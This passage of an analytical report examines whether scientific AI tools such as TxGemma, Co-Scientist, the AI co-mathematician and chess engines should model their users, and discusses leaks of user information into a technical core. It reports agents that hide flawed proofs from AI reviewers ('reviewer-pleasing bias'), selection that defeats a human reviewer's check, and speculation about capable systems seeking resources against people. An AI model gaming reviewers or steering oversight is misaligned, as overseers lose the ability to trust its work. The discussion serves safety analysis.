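Meta put a public demonstration of Galactica online in November 2022 and withdrew it within three days, after scientists showed that it produced confident and well-formatted falsehoods. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, and it was very popular with the public even though it also made things up. The two may have been received differently partly because Meta had offered Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, so many of the first people to try it could tell when it was wrong. Galactica's failure is better evidence about its reliability than about whether scientists wanted to ask questions in plain language.

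### What conversation cost TxGemma

Google's TxGemma, a family of models for drug development, gives the clearest measurement of what is lost when technical tools are absorbed into conversational models. Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) write in *TxGemma* that they added conversation because their earlier model, Tx-LLM, could predict properties of drugs but not discuss them, which they thought limited its value to scientists with complex questions. This is the developers' own judgement of what scientists need.

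TxGemma's developers started from Gemma-2, an open language model, and 66 public datasets about molecules, proteins, diseases and clinical trials. They turned about 7 million data points into short exercises, each with an instruction, some biochemical background, a question and an answer. A typical question is whether a given molecule can cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most foreign substances out of the brain. They trained the prediction version of TxGemma only on these exercises, and the chat version on 30 per cent drug exercises and 70 per cent general examples of following instructions.

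| Model with 27 billion parameters | How the chat version compares on drug tasks (median) | Score on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, before the drug training | 30% better | 75.4% |
| TxGemma, prediction version | 11% worse | 53.6% |
| TxGemma, chat version | – | 73.9% |

In a smaller pair of models, the chat version was 10 per cent worse than the prediction version. The gap was largest on tasks with a numerical answer.

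The loss may come partly from how Wang and colleagues divided the training. Both versions processed the same total amount of text, so the chat version went through the drug exercises fewer than four times, compared with 12 for the prediction version. A chat version that went through them 12 times might have lost less accuracy, but with the same mixture of text it would have needed more than three times as much computing.

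In return, users of the chat version can phrase their questions freely and ask for reasons. The prediction version can chat a little, but it gets worse when a prompt departs from the format of the exercises. In one example, the chat version predicts with a single letter that a molecule will cross the blood-brain barrier. When the user asks why, it mentions the molecule's solubility in fat, moderate weight and lack of charged groups. A chemist would give similar reasons, but the model produced them after its answer, so they may have played no part in it. Wang and colleagues evaluated the model's conversation with general benchmarks and examples like this one, which can't show whether such explanations help chemists choose better drugs.

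Using a language model for prediction did not by itself make the results consistently worse. The prediction version beat the best specialised model on 26 of the 66 tasks, and did better or nearly as well on 50. It was clearly worse on some others. When predicting how fast liver cells clear a drug, for example, its correlation with the measured values was 0.26, compared with 0.46 for MolE, a model built for small molecules.

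Google released both versions, which seems sensible because a chemist ranking a million compounds doesn't need conversation and would rather have the more accurate version.

### From Lean to English at the mathematical olympiad

In mathematics, Google moved from a formal language to ordinary prose within a year. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils with six problems worth seven points each. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated that year's problems into formal languages by hand. AlphaProof then looked for proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. AlphaGeometry 2 worked on the geometry problem. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem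 within minutes but took up to three days on others, while human contestants get nine hours in total.

AlphaProof had trained by trying to prove or disprove about a million problems, which a Gemini model had translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Whenever the checker accepted a proof, training reinforced the network that had found it. Mistranslations did little harm at this stage, because a mistranslated problem usually still gives the system something to prove. In the contest, a mistranslation could have led AlphaProof to prove the wrong theorem, which is presumably why people translated the problems there.

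For the 2025 contest, Google used a version of Gemini that worked from the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it solved five of the six problems within the time limit, for 35 points. Google had trained it further on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and given it some general hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems. It could also explore several possible solutions at once.

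Performance seems to have driven this change more than user demand did. Neither announcement mentions mathematicians asking for it, and Google was already testing a natural-language system on the 2024 problems when it announced AlphaProof's result. Luong and Lockhart call the new result a significant advance, and note that the old approach took days of computing and needed experts to translate. Users would also value not having to translate, so the two explanations overlap. Google also intended to offer a version of the model to paying subscribers, few of whom can write Lean.

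However, systems that use formal proofs also reached this standard. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's Lean-based system Aristotle performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, and two others solved all 12 problems from that year's Putnam, a competition for university students. Aristotle combines a search for formal proofs with informal reasoning, so ordinary mathematical language helped somewhat even here.

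The move to prose changed how people could check the work. Lean had verified AlphaProof's proofs without a person having to judge them. The contest's graders checked Gemini's proofs and described most of them as easy to follow. Expert graders can reliably check five solutions to problems they know well, but they would be a much weaker safeguard for hundreds of long proofs of new results. Google DeepMind warned in 2024 that systems working in natural language can produce plausible but incorrect steps.

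### Tools that language models call

Wang and colleagues also tried attaching their predictor to a conversational model. Their system, Agentic-Tx, is a Gemini model with 18 tools, including web search, chemistry software and both versions of TxGemma. When a user asks about a drug's safety, Gemini can send the molecule to the prediction version of TxGemma, which answers in its usual format, and then write a reply. This lets the user have a conversation without reducing the predictor's accuracy.

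Attachment does add a step at which something can go wrong, because the language model has to put the right question to the tool. Suppose a specialised tool answers a share a of well-posed questions correctly, a chat model that has absorbed the task answers a share b, and both systems understand the user equally well. If the language model passes on the question correctly with probability t, attachment gives more correct answers when

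t × a > b

or when t is above b/a. With a at 90 per cent and b at 80 per cent, the language model must get the handover right at least 89 per cent of the time. That shouldn't be hard if the tool needs only one molecule, but it might be if the tool needs a dozen settings that the user never mentioned.

Agentic-Tx's tools improved its test scores only slightly. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they raised the score on difficult chemistry and biology questions from 17.9 to 20.1 per cent, or about five more correct answers out of 235. On another chemistry test, they added one correct answer out of 47. On the first set, the agent relied mostly on searches of PubMed and Wikipedia, so the result is weak evidence about whether attaching specialised predictors helps.

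Attachment lets a developer switch to a newer language model while keeping the same specialist tools, a commercial advantage that may matter more than a few points on a test. Wang and colleagues ran Agentic-Tx with three successive versions of Gemini, and its score on the difficult questions rose from 11.9 to 14.5 to 20.1 per cent without any retraining of the drug predictors. With absorption, a developer would have had to train each new language model on drugs again.

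More than 2 million researchers have used AlphaFold, even though it has no conversational interface of its own. Often a biologist only has to look up a structure it has already predicted. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also model DNA, RNA and small molecules, but users still enter the molecules as a list.

General products such as Codex, which built Buntz's protein viewer, added conversation to AlphaFold from outside. Claude for Life Sciences, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, similarly connects the company's general model to databases and laboratory software that researchers already use.

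AlphaProof has also become a tool for a language model. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes a system in which agents plan a proof and can call AlphaProof for parts of it. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, an agent receives a Lean file with a gap where the proof should be, breaks the proof into smaller goals and sends some of them to AlphaProof. If a step fails, the agent divides it further. The system solved 9 of the 353 problems it attempted from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, including two that had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. A computer verified every proof, according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*.

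Google attached a language model here to plan, without adding any conversation. A mathematician only has to give it the theorem, stated in Lean. Developers can therefore have good technical reasons to use a language model, along with whatever model of humans it contains, even if their users never want to talk to it.

Wolfram Research, which sells the technical-computing system Mathematica, launched Wolfram|Alpha, a site that answers short plain-language questions, in 2009. In January 2023 the company's founder, Stephen Wolfram, proposed connecting the site to ChatGPT, which wrote fluently but made mistakes in arithmetic and facts that his software could compute. The connection launched that March. In December 2024 the company added an assistant to its notebooks that turns a plain description into code. Wolfram argued that people often have only a vague idea of what they want to compute and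 don't know how to express it precisely.

In Wolfram's notebooks, the assistant has to guess what the user means, which is again the problem of writing a specification. But it produces code that users can check if they know the language, and the engine then runs exactly that code.

### Co-Scientist

Some newer systems start with a scientist's whole project instead of a single tool. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an overview of AI in scientific discovery, distinguishes assistants from agents, which divide a large objective into smaller ones and pursue them more autonomously. One of its examples is Google's Co-Scientist, which first appeared in February 2025 and proposes hypotheses for scientists to test.

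*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a system that takes a research goal written in plain language, from a single sentence to a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The user can add preferences, such as a disease of interest, and constraints, such as the experiments their laboratory can perform. The system converts these inputs into a configuration with explicit criteria for judging hypotheses. While it works, the user can refine the goal, suggest hypotheses and criticise those the system has produced.

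Several language-model agents then generate hypotheses, review them and enter them in a tournament. For each match, an agent compares two hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between scientists, and picks a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as in chess. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to about a 76 per cent chance. Another agent refines the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament in turn.

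A persistent memory stores the state of the agents and of the work, so the system can run for a long time and restart after a failure. The memory seems to hold nothing about the scientist beyond the goal, preferences and feedback she has given for this project. On the five-step scale from the report's first section, this is mainly inference of intent (step 3). Her preferences persist, as they would in a lasting profile (step 4), but they are tied to this project. Gottweis and colleagues describe no general profile of her that would carry over to her next project.

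Their evaluations vary widely in how much they depend on somebody's approval. Gottweis and colleagues report that, across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose the longer the system computed. But a language model chose the winners and the system kept refining them, so the ratings rose partly because of the design. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings aren't based on independent ground truth.

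They also asked experts to rank the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals the experts had written. Co-Scientist ranked best, but its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than 2.5, the average across all four systems. The experts rated it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. The researchers say that reliable conclusions would require larger studies.

The laboratory tests are more informative. The system suggested approved drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed 30 leading suggestions and selected five, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells. The researchers then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease. Experts chose three, and one, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

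KIRA6 halved the viability of one leukaemia cell line at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while a comparison line without leukaemia required 180. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold gap. But two of the other three leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was considerably more toxic to the comparison cells than to those two lines.

In a separate project on liver scarring, the system proposed three targets for treatment, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue. It also took two days to arrive at an explanation for how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria. Another team had already found the same explanation but had not yet published it.

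A cell culture's response to a drug doesn't depend on how persuasively anyone argued for it, so these experiments provide an independent audit of the kind Kumar and Garrabrant want to preserve. But experts chose which drugs to test after reading the system's case for them, so a persuasive but wrong hypothesis would use up time and materials before failing in the laboratory. The hit rates also don't show how much the system contributed, because the experiments didn't include a comparison with drugs the same experts had picked without it.

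Gottweis and colleagues suggest that the system could later be trained on feedback from people and from experiments. Training on people's feedback would introduce the problems of acceptance signals. Experimental feedback would largely avoid them, but experiments are slow and expensive, while a scientist can give an opinion in seconds.

### The AI co-mathematician

Google DeepMind modeled its conversational system for mathematicians on coding agents. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues argue in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) that coding agents succeed partly because programmers already have design documents, automatic tests and records of every change. Mathematicians have few equivalents, and to use AI they move results manually between a chat window, a theorem prover and their own programs.

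The system begins by asking what the user wants. In the paper's example, a mathematician uploads an article about the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. He wants to prove upper bounds for some variants. The system replies that two variants are still open and asks which one interests him, and whether he wants to show that a known value is the best possible or would accept any new bound. It then drafts a research question and a list of goals, and he asks for changes to the wording. The system starts work only after he approves the goals.

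Several agents then pursue the goals in parallel, some searching the literature while others write programs or attempt proofs. The user can redirect them at any time, and the system asks the user for ideas when it gets stuck. Its main product is a working paper with margin notes that record the source of each claim, including any suggestions from the user.

The approved goals are close to a specification in ordinary language, and the opening dialogue produces one without the system having to predict what the user wants. The system also records failed attempts so that neither the user nor the agents repeat them. Like Co-Scientist, it has a long memory for the project but isn't described as keeping a profile of the user, so it also belongs mainly at step 3.

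For research of this kind, the model may need only information about the mathematics. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), Google's collection of case studies, advises researchers to give the model clear, self-contained definitions and to narrow the problem over several rounds. Gergely Bérczi, an early user of the co-mathematician, prepared a note with the background to his conjectures, the known methods and some directions to try.

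The system achieved its best-known result without conversation. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested it on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. For this test, the developers removed the opening dialogue, made solving the problem the only goal, and blocked any further input. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 per cent, while the Gemini model it is based on solved 19 per cent. This was a record in May 2026, though newer models have since passed it. Unlike most systems that Epoch tests, it had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on computing, so the gap partly reflects the extra time and computing. The system outperformed its base model without interacting with a user or modelling one.

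Evidence of the system's value to mathematicians is mostly anecdotal. Marc Lackenby typed in an open problem about finite groups, and the system, after confirming what he meant, set one group of agents to prove the statement and another to disprove it. A reviewing agent found a gap in one group's proof. Lackenby read the rejected proof, saw that its strategy was clever, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The problem was solved because the system showed him the failed attempt, which a system that returned only finished answers would not have done.

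Another early user, Semon Rezchikov, obtained a key lemma for his research. He also valued reaching a dead end quickly, because he might otherwise have spent a week on it. Other users found the system less effective. Zheng and colleagues do not say how many, and they selected the successes they describe, so these cases can't show how often the system helps.

The system has also shown a version of the problem that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, although its agents must satisfy AI reviewers rather than people before they can finish a report. When an agent can't repair a flawed argument, repeated revision sometimes hides the error from the reviewers without fixing it. Zheng and colleagues call this reviewer-pleasing bias. It can arise without a profile of the user if the reviewer has blind spots and there are enough rounds of revision. Zheng and colleagues say it is relatively rare and that people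 can also find such arguments hard to untangle.

Presentation makes this worse because mathematicians tend to associate a well-typeset document with careful reasoning, and language models produce perfect typesetting whether or not the argument is sound. The margin notes and the label "working document" are meant to counteract that impression.

Zheng and colleagues note that a formal prover such as AlphaProof could make the system's proofs more trustworthy, but they have not attached one yet. The prover would help only with statements that existing libraries of formal mathematics can express, and users would still have to check that the Lean version of a theorem matches what they meant.

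## Keeping the user model out of the technical core

A developer can offer conversation and still keep an independent check on the work by putting the two in different parts of the product. The *interface layer* turns the user's request into a task and presents the result, and it can model the user in as much detail as customers want. The technical core solves the task and receives no other information about the user. Clancey's GUIDON worked roughly this way, tutoring students about a diagnosis that MYCIN had already finished. ToM-SWE also puts the user model in a separate agent, but that agent passes its advice about the user directly to the agent that writes the code.

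### From request to presentation

Suppose a drone engineer types, "Make this bracket lighter, but it still has to survive a rough landing." The interface layer has to work out how rough a landing she means. It may have a record from past projects that she tests landings at 500 newtons, or it can prompt her for the figure. It then drafts a specification for the lightest bracket that fits in a space 80 millimetres long and keeps the stress below 150 megapascals under a load of 500 newtons. She approves the numbers, and the core, an optimisation program, searches for a shape that satisfies them. The interface layer then shows her the bracket and explains it in terms that suit her.

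This lets her check two things separately. Only she can judge whether the specification describes what she wants, but a second program can simulate the landing to check whether the bracket meets the specification. The user model could still mislead her by proposing too low a load or by describing the finished bracket too favourably. But it can influence the bracket's shape only through three numbers that she has seen.

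Those numbers carry some information about her, as Kumar and Garrabrant thought almost any task would. A choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits of information, so a number with three significant digits carries about 10 bits and the whole specification about 30. A 500-word conversation might contain 2,500 bits, using Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter of English. Much of the conversation would be about brackets, but it leaves far more room for information about her than the specification does.

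This design is less strict than the one in *Thoughts on Human Models*, which would let only people, or systems that don't model people, turn a vague task into a specification. In this design, a system with a user model drafts the specification, and the engineer has to read it carefully enough to catch mistakes. Reading three numbers is less work than writing them, but a specification for a whole aircraft would be harder to check.

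### Three ways the separation can leak

The simplest way for information about the user to leak into the core is through text. A developer may pass the user's whole message to the core because this takes less work than writing a specification and often improves the result. If the engineer mentions that her manager distrusts unusual-looking parts, a core that can process language may favour brackets that look conventional. The manager's approval is then weaker evidence that the bracket is sound.

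Information about users can also enter through retraining. Suppose the core receives only the three numbers, but its developer retrains it on records of which brackets engineers kept. The core can then learn what engineers like and which flaws they tend to miss. A log of the core's inputs won't show this, because the information entered its weights before the session.

Using users' reactions to choose which version of the core to release has a similar but much weaker effect. Picking the most popular of eight versions adds at most 3 bits of information per release, while training can draw on millions of reactions. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some methods that rely on human feedback could use a purely algorithmic source instead. For the bracket, that source could be the landing simulation.

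The third leak is through selection. Suppose the core returns 16 brackets that all meet the specification, and the interface layer shows the engineer the one it predicts she will like best. The choice can carry up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits about what she likes. It carries all 4 only if every bracket is equally likely to be a user's favourite and the interface layer always predicts it correctly. If half of all users preferred the same bracket and the rest were evenly divided among the other 15, the choice would carry at most about 3 bits.

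Four bits can be enough to ruin a review. Suppose half of the brackets have a flaw that the specification didn't cover, such as a tendency to crack after a hundred landings. As in the report's first example, the engineer passes 90 per cent of the sound brackets and 20 per cent of the flawed ones. If she passes a bracket chosen at random, there is an 82 per cent chance that it is sound.

If the interface layer could predict her verdict perfectly and showed her a random bracket from those she would pass, the chance that the bracket is sound would still be 82 per cent. She would get an acceptable bracket sooner, but her review would no longer add anything, because she would approve whatever she was shown.

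The result is much worse if the interface layer picks the bracket she would like most. Suppose 10 per cent of sound brackets look excellent to her and 80 per cent look acceptable. Of the flawed brackets, 15 per cent look excellent, because leaving out the material that prevents cracks makes a bracket look elegant, and 5 per cent look acceptable. There is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 16 looks excellent, but only 40 per cent of the excellent-looking ones are sound. Overall, about 46 per cent of the brackets she approves are sound, which is slightly worse than if she took one of the 16 at random without looking at it.

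A developer can look for each leak, but each requires different records and a different test.

| Leak | What to record | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Everything the core receives | Whether its output changes when the conversation changes but the specification doesn't |
| Retraining | The data and rewards used to train each version | Whether users approve of more of its work without independent tests finding it any better |
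| Selection | All the candidates and the rule for choosing among them | Whether approved work fails less often when users review a random candidate |

In the bracket example, the test for selection would compare a flaw rate of 54 per cent among approved brackets with a rate of 18 per cent. Thirty brackets of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference, but someone would have to fatigue-test them, because another round of review would miss the same flaws.

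A developer can also limit the effect of selection. If the interface layer may choose only among brackets within 1 per cent of the lightest, it can't add more than about 1 per cent to the weight. This limit doesn't prevent cracks, because the specification doesn't mention them.

### Chess engines and models of chess players

Stockfish, a free chess engine, searches possible continuations for the strongest move. It needs the position and a limit on how long to search, but no information about the person using it. Its developers measure progress by playing versions against each other. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18, which corresponds to an expected score of about 56 per cent against it.

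Stockfish has also come to rely less on human judgement. In version 16.1, its developers removed the last handcrafted rules for evaluating positions, leaving neural networks to evaluate them. They trained the current network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself.

Such engines are too strong to be enjoyable opponents for most people. Chess sites responded by limiting how far ahead the engine could search, and the free site Lichess offered eight difficulty levels. This met the demand for beatable opponents without requiring a model of human play, but players complained that the weakened engines didn't seem human.

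In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested that impression on games from Lichess. They ran 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, and measured how often each version chose the move the person had played. The versions matched people 33 to 41 per cent of the time. Weaker versions weren't better at predicting weaker players. For players of almost any level, the best predictor was one of the strongest versions, even though it played far better than they did. Leela matched at most 46 per cent of human moves.

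The researchers then built Maia, which uses a network like Leela's but learns from human games. They trained nine copies to predict the next human move, each on 12 million games between players of similar strength. At best, the copies predicted 52.9 per cent of moves correctly, and each was most accurate for players close to the level it had learned from. Searching ahead, which is essential to a strong engine, lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. One program with one setting would therefore have been a poor way to both play strong chess and predict human moves.

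They also trained a network to predict blunders, defined as moves that reduce a player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. A coach could use the network to warn a student about a difficult position, and an opponent could use it to set traps. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about the same kind of knowledge on a larger scale.

Later models of chess players use more information about the player. *Maia-2* (2024), which cites "unprecedented demand for chess education", introduced a single network that receives both players' ratings. The network's objective is to match human play at a given level, mistakes included, as *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) adds the time left on the clock, which helps most when a player is about to run out of time.

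Researchers can now also model individuals from far fewer games. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting the original Maia to one player took at least 5,000 of that player's games, while Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), needs about 20. On the five-step scale from the first section, these systems have moved from pooled statistics (step 2) towards a lasting profile (step 4), but Stockfish has stayed at step 1.

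The two kinds of system can even share a design. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) developed a network architecture and trained it separately for each job. They trained it on human games to produce Maia-3, which predicted 57.1 per cent of human moves, a record at the time. When trained on games that an engine had played against itself, the same architecture made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. The training data and the objective kept the human model out of the engine, so a developer needn't invent a different kind of network for each part of a product.

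### How coaching products use the engine

Players also want to know why a move is bad. Chess.com replaced a "Retry" button in its game review with an "Explain" button after users asked for deeper explanations, according to *Game Review's Coach Now With More In-Depth Line Explanation*.

A short post by AI Engineer (2026) describes a chess app associated with the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. Language models make things up when they have to reason about a chess position, so the developers divided the task. Stockfish evaluates the moves, other programs detect tactical ideas, and a language model only puts the results into English. When users flag bad commentary, a coding agent investigates and adjusts the prompts or the detectors. User feedback therefore changes the interface layer but not Stockfish.

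This approach could meet the demand for teaching because chess has a fixed objective. The rules define a win, so engines can play thousands of games against each other to establish which is stronger, with no need for human judgment. People building a coaching product can take the engine's evaluation as given and concentrate on the student. Stockfish's developers don't have to do anything, because anyone can build on their engine for free.

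Chess is an unusually easy case, though. A chess position is a complete specification of the problem, whereas the drone engineer had to decide what hers would be. Stockfish is also a volunteer project with no revenue to protect. A company selling an engine by subscription might have been more tempted to adjust it to subscribers' preferences.

Even in chess, researchers sometimes connect the two parts more closely. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, built a system in which a user can describe a player's strength or a preferred opening in ordinary language. A text network processes the description and influences a chess network whose own weights never change. If B_n is layer n of the chess network, its output is

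h_n = B_n(h_{n−1} + r_{n−1})

where r carries the influence of the text. At the start of training r is zero, so the system behaves exactly like the original chess network. After training, its choice of moves varies with the playing strength in the description.

Siu and Istead did this deliberately so that the network would imitate different players. But their work shows that a developer could truthfully say the core's weights hadn't changed even though the user's text was steering its output. Checking the weights would not reveal this influence, but changing the text for the same position would.

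*chess coach v6*, a small public dataset for training a coach, comes closer to a leak through selection. The coach receives several sound moves from an engine, along with an estimate of how likely a person at the student's level is to play each one. It could then recommend a move the student might have found, rather than the engine's top-ranked move. Choosing among four moves conveys at most 2 bits. It does little harm here because the engine has already evaluated all four by the only standard that counts in the game, whereas the test the brackets passed did not cover cracking.

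### Where users have little need to be understood

A user model adds little for customers if the customer is another program, if experts already write their requests in a formal language, or if later events show whether the answer was right. Weather forecasting largely meets all three conditions.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental organisation, began running an AI forecasting system operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one. The AI system takes the current state of the atmosphere on a grid, predicts its state six hours later, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. Much of its output goes to national weather services and companies, whose software processes the numbers. The forecasts can then be checked against the actual weather.

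Forecasters have scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. Under the Brier score, a forecast of rain with probability q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. If the true chance of rain is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q = p. With a true chance of 5 per cent, a forecast of 5 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.0475, and a forecast of 20 per cent has one of 0.07. A system that developers train and judge this way gains nothing by predicting what its users would like to be told.

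Whoever presents the forecast may still have a reason to change it. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, gave a 20 per cent chance of rain, it had historically rained only about 5 per cent of the time. People mind unexpected rain more than they mind carrying an umbrella for nothing, so a broadcaster gets fewer complaints if it exaggerates a small chance of rain. The broadcaster adds this bias in the interface layer, so keeping the forecasting model separate doesn't prevent it. But anyone can detect the bias by comparing the forecasts with rainfall records.

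Conversational products now use AI forecasts too. Google announced in November 2025 that its WeatherNext 2 model would supply forecasts to Gemini and other products. A chatbot advising someone on whether to take a coat might need to take into account how easily they feel the cold, but the forecasting model needs only a place and a time.

Proof checkers are even better protected. Mathematicians who use Lean have already learned its formal language, and some of its other users are programs, such as the agents that plan proofs for AlphaProof. Lean's kernel, a small core program, applies the same rules to every proof, no matter who wrote it or how convincing it looks.

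Harmonic, the company behind Aristotle, put a chat app on top of its Lean-based system in 2025. Adding conversation this way doesn't make the checker more lenient. Suppose Lean accepted 16 proofs of a theorem and the app showed the user the one she would like best. The choice could again carry 4 bits about her, but the theorem would be true whichever proof she saw. Selection did harm in the bracket example because the candidates had flaws nobody had checked for, and a valid proof can't have that kind of flaw.

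Mistranslation remains a danger, since the language model that turns the user's English into Lean could produce a theorem that is easier to prove than the one the user meant. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which would reveal an assumption added to fill a gap, but it can't detect that the theorem differs from what the user meant.

### Shah's objection

Most valuable work can't be scored like a forecast or checked like a proof. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. He treated each bit of information about what people want as halving the set of ways an AI system could behave. He argued that the most useful systems will be those that get the most bits and interpret them correctly. A system that does this must understand people very well, which requires a human model. Keeping human models out therefore limits how useful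 a system can be.

Shah granted that human models make audits less independent, but thought this changed the balance only slightly. He also suspected that many safety proposals seemed to work without human models only because their supporters had argued that the systems would be safe, but hadn't shown that they would be useful. He thought tools with formal specifications might be an exception, but expected those to have limited uses too.

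The separated design partly answers him, because the interface layer can gather information about what the user wants and put it into the specification. But the core can use only what the specification contains. Thirty bits can single out one possibility among about a billion, which may be plenty to specify a bracket but is far too little to specify how to run a company's supply chain well. A competitor that passed the core everything it knew about the company's managers might do the job better.

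Shah thought avoiding human models would matter mainly if one developer were so far ahead that it could accept building a less useful system, or if countries coordinated strongly to prevent dangerous systems. Neither condition holds in an ordinary competitive market.

### Garrabrant's replies

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question at length in February 2021, when Shah was at DeepMind. Shah's second concern was human oversight. People can train a system by judging only its results, or by also judging how it reached them. Feedback on the reasoning can catch a bad method that happens to give good answers, but it also teaches the system about the people giving the feedback.

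Shah first argued that a system's task affects how much it learns about people far more than the source of its feedback does. He thought a system trained to do physics under human supervision would have little reason to learn about people. Garrabrant replied that the supervision would bring in information about people even if the task didn't, and Shah accepted this for physics. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might increase the information about people in a physics system tenfold, a figure he said he had made up, but make almost no difference to a system for sales or marketing.

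Developers could avoid this by judging only results, but then the system has to discover how to reason for itself, through a long search that resembles evolution. Both men thought this was also dangerous, because the system might reason in ways that people can't follow. Shah also thought such a system would be much harder to build than one that learned reasoning from people.

Garrabrant's main reply was that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk. He didn't claim that systems without human models would probably succeed, but he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan, so he wanted researchers to explore both approaches. He thought they might find that the less familiar one was safer than it looked.

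He had also changed his mind about the best reason to avoid human models, and now emphasised what overseers could hope to detect by inspecting a system's internal workings. With perhaps 20 years of effort, they might learn to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of telling a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that does so to manipulate them. He therefore thought it safer to forbid all thinking about people, a rule overseers might be able to enforce.

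This argument gives developers another reason to separate the core from the interface layer. Overseers can't apply Garrabrant's rule to a whole conversational product, because the interface layer has to model people. They could apply it to a core like Stockfish, but not easily to a coding agent, because the same language model interprets the request and writes the code, and it learned to do both from human writing.

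Shah was more optimistic about oversight, and expected it to be good enough to prevent manipulation by a system that had learned about people. He agreed that a system without human models might be safer while it was only somewhat more capable than people. He was more worried about far more capable systems, which might seek resources, find that people were in the way, and learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant answered that nobody should rely on a system without human models forever. People could use it to develop some decisive technology, such as a reliable way to scan brains, and would then have to incorporate human values in another way.

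By the end, Shah was a little more interested in the approach, because feedback on reasoning might introduce unnecessary risks. He still wouldn't have put resources into it, and thought human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. But he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing, where success depends on predicting people.
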